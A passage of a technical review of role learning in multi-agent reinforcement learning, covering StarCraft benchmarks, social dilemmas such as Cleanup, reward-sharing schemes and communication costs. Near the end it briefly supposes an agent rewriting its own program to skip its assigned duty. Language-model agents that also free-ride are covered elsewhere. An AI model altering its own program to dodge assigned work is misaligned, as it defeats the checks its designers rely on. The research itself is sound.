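Wang and colleagues ran RODE on 14 StarCraft maps with eight seeds and compared it with QMIX, ROMA and three other algorithms. After 2 million steps, RODE had the highest median win rate by at least 1/32 on 10 maps, including all nine classed as hard or super hard in the benchmark. On the five easy maps, it usually needed more training than the other algorithms. Wang and colleagues suspect this is because RODE keeps exploring in battles where simply attacking is enough.

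The RODE paper also tests versions of the algorithm with parts changed or removed on the three most difficult maps. With random action sets instead of sets based on effects, RODE did no better than QMIX. A version that kept the two levels of decisions, but gave every role the full set of actions and dropped the learned action representations, performed about the same as QMIX. Most of the gain therefore came from limiting each role to actions with similar effects.

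The same structure helped with larger teams. Wang and colleagues trained RODE on Corridor and then moved its policy, without further policy training, to battles with more agents and enemies. Each added enemy brought a new attack, so the algorithm first had to collect some new experience and match the new attacks to similar old ones. With three times as many agents, RODE still won half of its games.

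### Fixed action sets and a preset number of roles

RODE freezes its action sets after 50,000 steps, or 2.5% of the training in the main comparison. The agents act at random at the start of that period, so the sets reflect the effects that actions have when barely trained agents take them. The method also assumes that an action has much the same effect wherever an agent uses it. That holds for "attack enemy 7", but in Overcooked a single "interact" action picks up onions, fills pots and serves soup, depending on where the cook stands, so grouping actions by effect could not separate a cook who handles onions from one who handles bowls.

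*LDSA* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) points to a related problem. Every StarCraft role needs to move, but clustering can leave a role without movement actions. According to the paper, RODE's code contains handwritten rules that keep these actions available to some roles under certain conditions. When Yang and colleagues removed the rules to test the algorithm without prior knowledge, RODE failed to learn good policies. Their main comparison doesn't include RODE with the rules, so it can't show how much of the failure comes from removing them. It does suggest that RODE, which was meant to discover roles by itself, relied partly on its designers' knowledge.

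LDSA leaves every action open to every role, which it calls a subtask. It gives each subtask a list of 64 numbers, $x_j$, and encodes an agent's history into a list of the same length, $x_{\tau}$. The agent picks subtask $j$ with probability

$$p_j = \frac{e^{x_\tau \cdot x_j}}{\sum_{l} e^{x_\tau \cdot x_l}}$$

so it tends to take subtasks that resemble its own record. Each subtask has its own policy, and all the agents that pick it train that policy together. The agents choose again at every step, and two extra loss terms keep this from falling apart. One pushes the subtasks' lists away from each other, and the other penalises sudden changes in an agent's choice. The agent's index number is part of its input, so two agents with the same view can still choose differently.

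On the same 14 maps, with five seeds, LDSA's median win rate was on average about 7% higher than the baselines'. The margin was at least 15% on Corridor and two other super hard maps, while on the easy maps LDSA did about as well as QMIX. Without its two extra loss terms, LDSA did worse than QMIX, much as ROMA had. Yang and colleagues tuned the weights of these terms on Corridor, one of the maps with the largest margins, but kept the baselines at their default settings. In their comparison, ROMA did worse than QMIX on most maps.

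LDSA's designers must choose the number of subtasks in advance, and Yang and colleagues chose four. In their replay of a Corridor battle, the team had fewer distinct jobs than subtasks. The algorithm put dead agents into one subtask and used two others for nearly the same job, concentrating fire on an enemy, choosing between them by whether the attacker was healthy.

RODE also uses a preset number of groups: three when all enemies were alike, five when they differed and two when there was only one enemy. Zeng and colleagues call RODE highly sensitive to such settings and propose SIRD, which finds the number of groups itself. Like RODE, SIRD learns a vector for each action. It then links actions whose vectors correlate, drops the weak links and arranges the actions in a tree, using an entropy measure that favours keeping strongly linked actions on the same branch. Each main branch becomes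 a role.

The complete algorithm won 95.3% of battles on hard maps, compared with 89.9% for the best algorithm without roles and 88.4% for RODE. On super hard maps it won 95.7%, while RODE won 92.7%. Its results also varied less, with a standard deviation of 3.1 on the super hard maps compared with 9.2 for RODE.

The improvement over RODE is smaller than the paper's text suggests. The text gives RODE's average win rate over all 13 maps as 86.4%, about 10 points behind, but the win rates in the paper's table average about 91.7%, or 5 points behind. Some of the remaining gap may come from the mixing network, since Zeng and colleagues used a newer one than RODE's. On one map, though, their roles improved both QMIX and the newer algorithm, QPLEX.

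SIRD also has its own setting, the maximum tree height. A maximum of 2 worked better on one map and 3 on another.

### R3DM: roles that change what happens next

All these algorithms infer roles from what agents have already seen or done. *R3DM* (2025) shows how this can fail, using the example of two drones that have to put out two fires. The drones start in similar places with similar observations, so an algorithm that relies on their past gives them the same role, and both fly to the same fire. The R3DM algorithm tries to make an agent's future observations and actions depend on its role.

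R3DM aims to maximise the mutual information between a role and the agent's future, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The algorithm can't calculate this directly, so it maximises a lower bound that holds under the paper's approximations. One part of the bound, taken from an earlier algorithm called ACORM, ties roles to past behaviour. ACORM sorts the agents' histories into a preset number of clusters and trains role representations to be similar within a cluster and different between clusters.

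The other part is new and takes the form of extra reward. An agent earns a bonus if its role changes which actions it prefers. R3DM compares the agent's action probabilities under its own role with their average over the roles of all the agents in the team, its own included. Suppose there are two agents, and one would attack 90% of the time under its own role and 10% under its teammate's. The average is 50%, and the bonus before weighting is

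$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.37$$

The first bonus is zero if the role makes no difference. A second bonus uses two learned models of the environment, one that takes the agent's role as input and one that doesn't. This bonus is larger when the model with the role is better at predicting what the agent will see next.

The paper compared R3DM with six baselines on six hard and super hard StarCraft maps and on the randomised maps of SMACv2, using five seeds. The baselines included QMIX, ACORM, and algorithms that group agents or reward them for being different. R3DM improved win rates by up to 20%, with the clearest gains on the most difficult fixed maps. In one of those battles, R3DM sent a single ranged unit to lure three enemies away while its other units split into two groups. ACORM's agents had distinct roles at the start, but soon all attacked together and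 lost.

The agents in these experiments predict one step ahead. Predicting two steps ahead gave no significant improvement, and predicting five or ten steps ahead made the agents worse, probably because prediction errors accumulate. The models also do not account for teammates' actions, so a drone cannot predict from its own model that a teammate is about to reach the fire.

R3DM also requires a preset number of roles, usually three. On one map, final performance did not differ significantly with anywhere from two to eight roles, although the team learned fastest with three. The setting is therefore less of a concern than in RODE, at least on that map. Other algorithms from 2025 have different goals for learned roles. CORD, for example, is meant to produce roles that generalise better than predefined ones.

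### Paying agents to be different

R3DM is one of several algorithms that reward diversity among agents. CDS rewards each agent for behaving differently from its teammates, and EOI trains a classifier to recognise agents from their observations. Such rewards are attractive when agents that share a network behave too much alike. Yang and colleagues give the example of simulated football, where agents sharing all their weights tend to chase the ball together.

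A diversity bonus can change what the team is trying to maximise. Suppose the best plan is for everyone to act alike, which earns 10 points, while splitting up earns 9.5. If splitting up also brings a bonus of 1, the learners will prefer it, at 10.5 to 10, and lose half a point of task reward. Where Amir and colleagues' theory predicts no gain from specialisation, a diversity bonus can help agents explore but cannot raise the best task reward they could reach.

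Rewarding agents for the wrong kind of difference can hurt performance even when they need different jobs. CDS consistently earned lower total rewards than R3DM on the SMACv2 maps. The R3DM paper attributes this to CDS pushing every agent to differ from all the others, which disrupts teamwork. A team of five units may need only two or three jobs, with several units doing the same one. R3DM rewards differences between roles, so agents with the same role can still behave alike.

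ROMA and LDSA are less exposed to this problem because their extra terms shape the networks' internal representations and don't add to the reward, so the team still estimates the value of its actions from the score alone. However, the extra terms can slow learning if the task doesn't benefit from distinct roles.

*Breaking the Mold* (Juang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses another way to get diversity, called Comparative Advantage Maximization. The method first trains one network to play many characters in a mobile fighting game. The network receives the character's identity as an input and practises against earlier versions of itself. Each character then gets its own policy, which trains against a frozen copy of the general network and keeps whatever beats it. The name comes from economics, where a comparative advantage is what someone does relatively well.

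The specialists' win rate was 13.2% higher than that of agents trained with an existing population method, NeuPL, over 1,000 games per pairing. Seven of the eight improved. In a second test, 14 of 16 specialists outperformed the agents they had started from. Juang and colleagues also measured how differently the characters used their skills. The average distance between two characters' patterns of skill use rose from 0.921 to 1.059, a 14.9% gain in diversity. The experiment measured this gain against Juang and colleagues' own general policy, although the abstract describes it as relative to state-of-the-art systems.

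These figures are little evidence of how well agents divide work in a team, because the matches were one against one, so no agent relied on another to do a different job, and the characters had different skills from the start. The training order, in which agents learn together first and then specialise, does carry over to teams. However, every agent needs a separate round of training, and Juang and colleagues warn that this becomes slow for large populations.

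### How much of the gain survives a better baseline

RODE and LDSA both had their largest margins on the same three super hard maps, where plain QMIX seemed to fail: Corridor, a mixed battle of 8 units against 9, and a battle of 6 against 8. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Harding and colleagues, 2021) tested whether the method or its settings caused the poor results. It kept the method the same and changed the settings, for example with a different optimiser, a longer period of random exploration and, on one map, a larger network.

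| Map | QMIX, original settings | QMIX, tuned for each map | QMIX, general settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 6 against 24 | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Mixed units, 8 against 9 | 3% | 93% | 75% |
| 6 against 8 | 0% | 93% | 84% |

The last column is the fairer test because it uses the same settings on every map, except for longer exploration on the final map. QMIX has no role variable, and all its agents share a network, yet it won most of the battles that had seemed to need learned roles.

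Hu and colleagues did not retest any role-learning algorithm, and those algorithms might also improve with better settings. Their experiments used up to 10 million steps of experience, while RODE's main comparison stopped at 2 million. Win rates also depend on the version of StarCraft, as R3DM's paper notes. For these reasons, the results from Hu and colleagues cannot show which algorithm is better, but they do show that a large margin over an untuned QMIX is weak evidence that roles help.

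*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reached a similar result with six seeds and a direct comparison with RODE. It tested MAPPO and a simpler relative, IPPO, in which no part of the training algorithm sees the whole team. With more training than RODE had received, both matched or exceeded RODE's win rates on nearly every map. RODE's remaining advantage may be that it reached good strategies from less experience. That matters much more for real robots, where each step is expensive, than in a simulator that produces 10 million steps in nine hours.

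The missing comparison needs both a tuned baseline without roles and a team with hand-designed roles. None of the experiments with ROMA, RODE, LDSA, SIRD or R3DM included hand-designed roles, although their papers cite the effort of designing such roles or their inflexibility as a reason to learn them. On Corridor, a designer could have written one decoy role and five attacking roles in a few lines and trained that team for the same 2 million steps. Hong's study comes closest, comparing agents with given role labels to agents without them, but it has no algorithm that learns roles.

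The choice of maps also favoured learned roles. ROMA, RODE, LDSA and SIRD were compared with other algorithms on the original StarCraft maps, where a team can memorise who does what. Researchers still use those maps alongside the randomised ones, as in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

R3DM's results are less impressive on the randomised maps than on the fixed ones. In two of the three five-against-five battles, its win rate was about the same as ACORM's, though it often earned more reward. Every algorithm struggled in the 10-against-11 battles, which the paper attributes to the wide range of possible teams. R3DM learned slightly faster there and won more often with two of the three factions. The paper cites one of these as an example of a gain of up to 20%, but if that figure is relative, a team that won 20% of its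 battles would now win 24%.

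## Individual rewards and the necessary jobs that pay nothing

The StarCraft agents in the last section share one reward, so the unit that lures enemies away and dies gets as much as the units that win the battle. If each unit were rewarded only for its own kills, no agent would have a reason to be the decoy. In Cleanup, the group likewise needs someone to clean the water, but the cleaner gets no reward for doing it.

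### Why a vital job stays empty

Suppose five agents share an orchard, and in each round every agent either cleans the water or picks apples. Two cleaners keep the water clean enough to grow eight apples, and one cleaner keeps it clean enough to grow four. The pickers split the crop equally.

| Cleaners | Apples | Each picker gets | Each cleaner gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
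| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The group does best with two cleaners, but each agent does better if someone else cleans. A cleaner that switches to picking gets a reward of 1 instead of 0, although the group loses four apples. The remaining cleaner gets 0 whether it cleans or stands in an empty orchard, so it has no reason to keep cleaning.

Researchers test for this kind of conflict, called a social dilemma, with a Schelling diagram, which plots the rewards of cooperators and defectors against the number of teammates who cooperate. Guo and colleagues give three conditions for a social dilemma. Everyone must earn more when all cooperate than when none do, a cooperator must earn more among cooperators than among defectors, and a defector must earn more than a cooperator either when few teammates cooperate ("fear") or when many do ("greed").

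Hughes and colleagues drew the diagram for Cleanup by training some agents that could not clean and others that received a small extra reward for the group's success. With four cooperating teammates, the defectors earned more than the cooperators. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) found the same pattern among human players.

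Guo and colleagues repeated the test in their version of Cleanup with five copies of the language model GPT-6 Luna, instructing some to care about the group and others only about themselves. They found greed but no fear. A lone cooperator among four defectors earned more than an agent in a team of five defectors, because apples grow only if somebody cleans, and a cleaner can still pick some of them. Cleanup is therefore more likely to end up with too few cleaners than with none. In the orchard example, the job can stay empty because a cleaner can never pick.

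Selfish learners can also crowd into the same job. In the two-agent model of *Competitive exploration in structured environments* (2026), a small reward is nearby and a larger one is far away. Both agents stay near the small reward when the distant one is not worth the trip for a single agent. If the distant reward is somewhat larger, both travel to it, although the pair would earn more if one stayed. The nearby reward then goes uncollected much of the time, and the agents split the distant one whenever they both reach it.

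Shared reward removes the conflict of interest. If the five agents in the orchard split all the apples equally, a cleaner who stops cuts its own share from 1.6 apples to 0.8. The agents still face credit assignment, the problem of working out which actions raised the team's score. The two problems need different solutions, because better estimates of who contributed will not make a selfish agent clean, and rewarding the cleaners does not help agents that already aim to raise the team's score but cannot tell which actions do so.

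### Fines and payments between roles

Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, modelled role choice under individual reward. A hundred simulated individuals live on a ten-by-ten grid whose edges wrap around, so each has eight neighbours. At every step each individual chooses a role $\rho$, receives a reward $r$ and updates its estimate of what that role is worth:

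$$Q(\rho) \leftarrow Q(\rho) + \alpha\,[\,r - Q(\rho)\,]$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ determines how far one reward moves the estimate. An individual usually picks the role with the highest estimate and occasionally tries another at random.

In one of the two games, a settlement needs food, cleaning and defence. Foragers can get food on their own. Hunters earn more, but only if at least five individuals in a neighbourhood hunt at once. Cleaners stop waste from reducing their neighbours' rewards, and soldiers stop attackers from stealing them, but neither earns anything. Purely selfish learners all became foragers, so nobody cleaned or stood guard.

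Yaman and colleagues then added a second stage to each step, in which individuals pay or fine their neighbours. The amounts come from a table with one number for each pair of roles, so four roles need 16 numbers. A payment moves reward from the payer to the receiver, and a fine moves it from the offender to whoever imposes the fine. Individuals with too little reward to make a payment skip it.

An evolutionary algorithm sets the table. It starts with random amounts, changes them slightly, lets a group learn under the new table and keeps the change if the group's average payoff rises. Each rule also carries a small penalty, which favours short tables. In a settlement with heavy waste and no attacks, one search ended with only two rules, under which hunters fine foragers 1.45 and pay cleaners 0.60.

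These rules make cleaning worthwhile. A cleaner surrounded by eight hunters receives 8 × 0.60 = 4.80 per step. A hunter earns 6 and keeps 5.40 after giving 0.60 to one cleaner, so a hunter in a clean settlement still earns slightly more than a cleaner. But if the cleaner starts hunting and no other cleaner is nearby, waste builds up around it until the waste cancels the full 6.

In both games, groups with sanctions earned more than two kinds of altruistic groups, which earned more than purely selfish groups. In one kind of altruistic group, individuals learned only from their neighbours' average payoff, and in the other they weighted that average and their own payoff equally. Yaman and colleagues did not test why the altruists earned less than the groups with sanctions, but credit assignment is a plausible reason. The neighbours' average depends on many choices besides the individual's own,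 while a payment for cleaning goes directly to the cleaner.

The comparison also included something close to an assigned-role control, in which a genetic algorithm searched directly for the best role at each place on the grid and individuals kept those roles for life. These groups earned the most, and the groups with sanctions came closest to them. Yaman and colleagues did not give the two searches equal computing effort. The fixed groups also did no trial and error during their lifetimes, so their score is best read as an upper limit on what the learners could earn.

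All of this assumes that sanctioning is compulsory, so individuals cannot choose whether to pay or fine, or how much. If it were voluntary, a hunter could keep its 0.60 and still live in a clean settlement, as long as the other seven hunters paid. Each hunter would prefer the others to pay, which recreates the original dilemma at the level of sanctioning. Yaman and colleagues call this the second-order free-rider problem. They justify their assumption by supposing a further norm that requires everyone to sanction, citing laboratory and ethnographic evidence.

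The choice of rules is less decentralised than their enforcement, because an algorithm selects them by the average payoff of the whole group and no individual can change them. Someone building a team of artificial agents this way would have to run that algorithm. The selection matters a great deal, because compulsory sanctions can steer learners towards any behaviour, useful or not.

In the second game, herders share a pasture and can graze greedily or with restraint, while unpaid workers make the grass grow faster. Selfish herders all grazed greedily and soon exhausted the grass. With the penalty on long tables, only 4 of 30 searches found rules that worked in one version of the pasture, and only 7 of 30 in another. The 2022 preprint of *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* also reports that rules evolved for one learning rate often worked worse for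 individuals who learned five times as fast. New searches found suitable rules for the faster learners.

### Small teams inside a larger group

Another solution is to share reward among only some of the agents. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided a population into teams and split rewards equally within each team but not between teams. They first worked out when this makes cooperation the more rewarding choice in a prisoner's dilemma, where an agent can give up reward $c$ so that its partner gains a larger benefit $b$.

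Helping a stranger changes an agent's reward by $-c$, whatever the stranger does. Helping a teammate adds $b - c$ to the pair's total, and the agent gets half, so its reward rises by $(b-c)/2$. Now suppose that an agent does not know whom it will meet, and that the partner is a teammate with probability $\nu$. Cooperation pays if

$$\nu\,\frac{b-c}{2} - (1-\nu)\,c \;\ge\; 0$$

Multiplying by 2 and collecting the terms with $\nu$ gives $\nu(b+c) \ge 2c$, or

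$$\nu \;\ge\; \frac{2c}{b+c}$$

With $c = 1$, the chance of meeting a teammate must be at least 1/3 when $b = 5$ and at least 2/3 when $b = 2$.

Radke and colleagues tested this with 30 learning agents in two to fifteen equal teams. An agent was equally likely to meet a member of any team, so $\nu$ was 1 divided by the number of teams. With $b = 2$, the rewards roughly followed the condition. With $b = 5$ or $b = 10$, agents earned about as much in every arrangement with teams as they did in a single team of 30, even though the condition favoured defection in 7 of the 12 cases.

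Part of this surprise comes from the formula, which assigns an agent the full cost of helping an outsider, although in the experiments teammates shared that cost too. For a team of $m$ agents, helping a teammate changes each member's reward by $(b-c)/m$ and helping an outsider changes it by $-c/m$. The same steps then give the easier condition $\nu \ge c/b$, which is 1/5 for $b = 5$ and favours defection in only 4 of the 12 cases.

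Neither condition fully describes these agents, because they could see which team their partner belonged to. With five teams and $b = 2$, they helped teammates and defected against everyone else. With $b = 5$, they learned to help outsiders too, which reduced their own team's reward, possibly because a loss of 1 split six ways is hard to notice among the changes in five teammates' rewards.

Cleanup is a harder test, since agents have to learn to clean through long sequences of moves. Radke and colleagues trained six agents in four arrangements, eight runs each. Two teams of three and three teams of two both earned more than either a single team of six or six agents with individual rewards. The table shows the most common division of work in each arrangement.

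| Arrangement | Cleaners | Pickers | Group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six agents with individual reward | 1 | 5 | Low, because few apples grew |
| Three teams of two | 2 | 4 | Highest |
| Two teams of three | 2 | 4 | Highest |
| One team of six | 4 | 2 | High, but below the smaller teams |

With individual reward, five agents relied on a single cleaner. With one shared reward, too many agents cleaned, although in two of the eight runs three agents cleaned and three picked apples. The smaller teams avoided both mistakes. However, with three teams of two, there can be just two cleaners if one whole team picks apples and relies on the other two teams to clean, and this arrangement was less equal than two teams of three. No group had two assigned cleaners and four assigned pickers, so the experiment does not show how much reward the learners lost by having to find that split themselves.

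A single team of six did worse even though its members had no conflict of interest. *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* (Radke, Larson and colleagues, 2023) describes two opposite effects of adding teammates. The helpful effect is that agents learn sooner to value actions such as cleaning, which earn no reward themselves but let someone collect one elsewhere. An agent working alone gets 0 at the moment it cleans. With teammates, it gets a share of the reward if one of them is picking an apple at that moment, which is more likely in a larger team.

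The harmful effect is on credit assignment. The paper proves that as a team grows without limit, the shared reward approaches the average reward of all agents and carries no information about what any one agent did. In a simplified case where $n$ teammates' rewards vary independently, an agent's own effect on the average shrinks as $1/n$, while the noise from the others shrinks only as $\sqrt{n-1}/n$. The ratio of effect to noise therefore falls as $1/\sqrt{n-1}$, so it is half as large in a team of five as in a pair, and a third as large in a team of ten.

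In a small test game, a single agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward, a pair earned 66.5%, and larger teams earned less than the pair. In Cleanup with a single team, reward was highest with two or four agents, half of them cleaning and half picking. With six agents, three cleaned, and two of those tended to clean the same stretch of water. The best team size will differ in other games, and the theorems don't provide a way to calculate it.

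### Learning whom to pay

Yaman and colleagues fix the payments for the whole group, and Radke and colleagues fix the teams. Agents can also learn how much reward to pass to one another. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Roles with Emergent Social Value Orientations*, built an algorithm called RESVO in which these payments also define the roles. If $r_i$ is the reward that agent $i$ earns from the game and $w_{ij}$ is the fraction of it that $i$ passes to $j$, agent $j$ learns from

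$$\tilde r_j = w_{jj}\,r_j + \sum_{i \ne j} w_{ij}\,r_i$$

In RESVO, each agent gives fractions of its reward to the others. After the others adapt their behaviour, RESVO adjusts each agent's fractions to increase that agent's own reward from the game. If sharing leads a teammate to clean more, a picker gets more apples and learns to keep sharing.

Agent $j$'s role is the list of reward fractions it receives, including the fraction of its own reward that it keeps. Each agent's policy takes its recent roles as input. Another training term, similar to one in ROMA, makes an agent's role predictable from its past behaviour. The designer sets $k$, the maximum number of independent patterns in the table of fractions, which is in effect the number of roles.

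Li and colleagues compared RESVO with LIO, LToS and D3C, three other algorithms in which agents influence each other's rewards. In Cleanup with two agents, LToS and D3C produced almost no cleaning, while RESVO and LIO both ended up with one cleaner and one picker. In RESVO, the picker gave reward to the cleaner and received almost none back. In LIO, the cleaner also gave reward to the picker and cleaned less steadily.

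With ten agents on a larger map, RESVO earned about twice as much as LIO over ten runs. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to stable roles, since LIO's agents kept switching between cleaning and picking. They expect changing roles to work better in tasks where the required jobs change, and acknowledge that fixed roles can leave some agents with much less reward than others.

ROMA's learned roles did not solve a repeated prisoner's dilemma without payments. The agents learned to cooperate at first, but once one agent defected, its role kept it defecting. Li and colleagues did not run ROMA on Cleanup.

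RESVO is sensitive to the number of roles. Two roles should be enough for the ten-agent game, and three or four also worked. With $k = 1$, all agents had similar roles and earned little. With $k = 9$, the roles became close to random and performance fell again. The experiments did not include a team with assigned cleaners, though a designer who knows the task needs two roles could probably also name them.

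### Telling specialisation from free-riding

A falling number of cleaners can be good or bad news. The group may have learned that two agents can keep the water clean, or the others may have stopped helping. Guo and colleagues looked for a way to tell these apart in OpenSocialJax, their benchmark for language-model agents. They first measured how widely a team shares the cleaning. If $s_i$ is agent $i$'s share of all the waste that the team removes, the effective number of cleaners is

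$$\frac{1}{\sum_i s_i^2}$$

The effective number of cleaners, which is one divided by the sum of the agents' squared shares of the cleaning, is 5 if five agents clean equally and 1 if one agent does everything. If one agent does 70% and another 30%, it is $1/(0.49 + 0.09)$, or about 1.7.

Each team consisted of five copies of one model and played five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map. Each agent was told that only the apples it ate itself would count. The agents could not talk to one another, but each kept notes from one trial to the next. The effective number of cleaners fell in almost every team, so this measure alone could not show which teams had a problem.

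Guo and colleagues therefore checked whether total cleaning and returns (apples eaten) fell between the second trial and the fifth. They left out the first trial because the agents were still learning how the cleaning tools worked.

| Model | Total cleaning | Returns | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | High, slight fall | Held or rose | Specialisation |
| Gemma 4 31B | High | Held or rose | Specialisation |
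| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Clearly lower | Fell | Free-riding |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Slight fall | Fell | Unclear |

The smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, cleaned more over time and spread the work more widely, apparently because it took longer to master the tools. Each model played on only three maps, so the results are a better guide to the method than to how the models rank.

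The agents' notes support this interpretation. In one GPT-6 Luna team, an agent ate 39 apples in the second trial without cleaning, while a teammate removed 49 patches of waste and ate none. One agent concluded, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting." Guo and colleagues suggest that such agents see only their own apples, so they credit their success to picking and overlook the cleaning that made it possible. Individual reward can therefore create a credit-assignment problem as well as a conflict of interest. In a Claude Opus 5.5 team, however, an agent noted which kinds of waste its teammates were treating and chose to clear what they left behind.

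The test needs to measure both cleaning and returns, because less cleaning doesn't always lower returns. In Radke and colleagues' work, six agents earned more with two cleaners than with four. If cleaning falls and returns rise, the group was probably cleaning too much before. If cleaning holds steady and returns fall, something else is the cause, such as agents competing for the same apples.

The test can also miss exploitation, because it measures only the team as a whole. Guo and colleagues put five different models in one game. Claude Opus 5.5 did a growing share of the cleaning, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B almost stopped cleaning. The mixed team ate more apples than any single-model team except the all-Claude one, so the division of work was a success by team totals. But Claude earned far less than it did among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained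 the most. Comparing each agent's return with its share of the work would reveal this.

### What the repairs cost

Most of these solutions require agents to watch one another. In Yaman and colleagues' model, each individual must know the roles of eight neighbours, so 100 individuals make 800 observations per step, compared with 9,900 if everyone watched everyone. The number of observations grows only in proportion to the population. In RESVO, each agent bases its payments on the actions of all the others, so the table of fractions has 100 entries for ten agents and 400 for twenty.

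Other methods need to know what the others earn. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, train each agent on a mixture of its own return $R_1$ and the other's $R_2$. For two agents with equal weights and positive returns, the mixture is

$$u = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}R_1^{\,\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}R_2^{\,\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

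At $\rho = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and lower values of $\rho$ penalise inequality. In Cleanup and a second social dilemma, this training led to higher and more equal rewards than standard selfish learning and an earlier method based on inequity aversion.

The fairness term can discourage lasting roles. Suppose a permanent cleaner and a permanent picker earn 0 and 10 apples, while two agents who take turns earn 4 each because they lose time walking. Specialising scores higher at $\rho = 1$, by 5 to 4, but taking turns scores higher at $\rho = 0.5$, by 4 to 2.5. A designer who wants fairness may therefore have to give up some of the output that lasting roles provide.

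*Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) tries to avoid observing other agents' rewards by having each agent estimate how the others are doing. This worked less reliably when agents could see only part of the map. Cooperation survived when concern for others was part of the policy update, but collapsed when an aversion to inequality was part of the reward.

The method also did not remove the burden on the cleaners. In one version, five agents produced 1,551 apples, an average of about 310 per agent, but the poorest agent got only 78. The researchers tried 24 settings of a mechanism meant for jobs that agents can take in turns. The best setting raised the lowest return to 86, within the normal variation between runs. The four strongest settings cut total output to between 481 and 830 apples without helping the poorest agent. The researchers explain that cleaning is continuous, so it does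 not divide naturally into turns.

Payments also reduce the payer's reward, by an amount that depends on the method. In Yaman and colleagues' model, hunters' payments come out of their own rewards. In RESVO, the fractions an agent keeps and gives away do not have to add up to 1. A picker with 10 apples could keep 90% and pass 30% to another agent, so the two would learn from a total of 12. This is harmless as a training signal, but it would not work if agents had to pay each other in real money or computing time.

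In a three-agent game where two agents hold a lever so that a third can open a door, agents trained with RESVO nearly stopped giving each other rewards once their roles had settled, but in Cleanup the picker kept rewarding the cleaner. Agents trained with LIO kept giving rewards in both games, and Li and colleagues think this made their learning less stable.

Every method also leaves a decision to the designer, such as the size of the teams or the number of roles. The most direct choice is to write the cleaning duty into the agents' programs. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) did this with an automated search for ten agents in Cleanup, which produced programs that rotate the duty or assign cleaners. The paper notes that self-interested agents would not settle into these arrangements on their own. An agent that could rewrite its own program to earn more would have a reason to skip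 its turn, and the group would again need someone to check that the agents do their share.

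## Messages, training and team size

Emergent roles can work without messages, because each agent acts on what it sees. Assigned roles can too, if the designer fixes them beforehand, as in robot soccer formations. With either kind, a team needs messages when its roles must change in response to something only some members can see. Emergent roles therefore save communication only compared with roles that a coordinator keeps revising.

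It remains open whether emergent roles still work in larger teams than assigned roles do, at least for agents that are not language models. None of the experiments below trained both kinds of team at several sizes with the same training budget. Most used fewer than ten agents, and the largest used 20.

### Counting messages

Suppose a team has to assign roles before each decision. A coordinator outside the team can receive one report from each of the $N$ agents and send each one an instruction, which takes $2N$ messages. If every agent instead writes to each of the other $N-1$ agents, the total is $N(N-1)$. Both methods take six messages for three agents, and using a coordinator takes fewer for any larger team.

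| Organisation | 4 agents | 16 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles agreed beforehand, or learned and based only on each agent's own view | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A coordinator hears from and instructs every agent | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Agents write only to those with the same role (four equal roles) | 0 | 48 | 960 |
| Every agent writes to every other | 12 | 240 | 4,032 |

The communication load depends on how many messages agents have to process as well as how many they send. On a shared radio channel, one broadcast reaches everybody, so 64 agents can all inform one another with 64 transmissions, but each agent still has to process 63 messages. A coordinator has to read all 64 reports while the team waits.

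Both costs fall if roles change less often. A coordinator that revises the roles of 64 agents once every 20 decisions sends and receives an average of 6.4 messages per decision. For a team with slow-changing roles, eliminating the coordinator may save too little to matter.

Agents can also watch one another instead of exchanging messages. *Learning from My Partner's Actions* (2019) tested this in a simulated game in which agents carry a table past obstacles. In some teams, agents sent each other the exact location and shape of the nearest obstacle. In the silent teams, a "speaker" showed what it had seen through its movements, and its partner, the "listener", interpreted them. Some silent teams kept these roles throughout, and others swapped them at regular intervals. The silent teams performed almost as well as teams that exchanged equivalent messages.

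The designers assigned these roles, so the experiment is evidence that assigned roles can produce a saving that people usually associate with emergent ones. The method works fully only if an agent's actions can convey everything it observes. A partner can infer an obstacle from a swerve, but can't tell from a cook's walk to the counter how long the soup has been cooking.

### Costs that move into training

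A team that acts without communicating has usually shared a lot of information during training. With 16 agents and 10 million steps of central training, the learning algorithm processes 160 million observations. A coordinator for the same team would handle that many messages in 5 million decisions. In a simulator, this data never leaves the computer, but robots that learn in the field would have to transmit it.

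O'Flynn and Šiljak (2025) argue most directly for emergent roles in *Emergence of Roles in Robotic Teams with Model Sharing and Limited Communication*. They argue that managing explicit roles becomes impractical as a team grows, while roles that develop through reward need neither central control nor much communication. In their experiment, five agents gather resources on a 100 by 100 grid and compete with five simple scripted opponents. Only one agent, the leader, learns. It periodically copies its network to its four allies, with small random changes to the weights.

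When only the leader learned and copied its network to its allies, a training step took about 20% as long as when all five agents learned separately. The team with one learner gathered more on average, although the five separate learners beat the opponents more often. In the version with ten rounds of copying, the leader sends about 40 copies of its network, and each extra ally would add ten.

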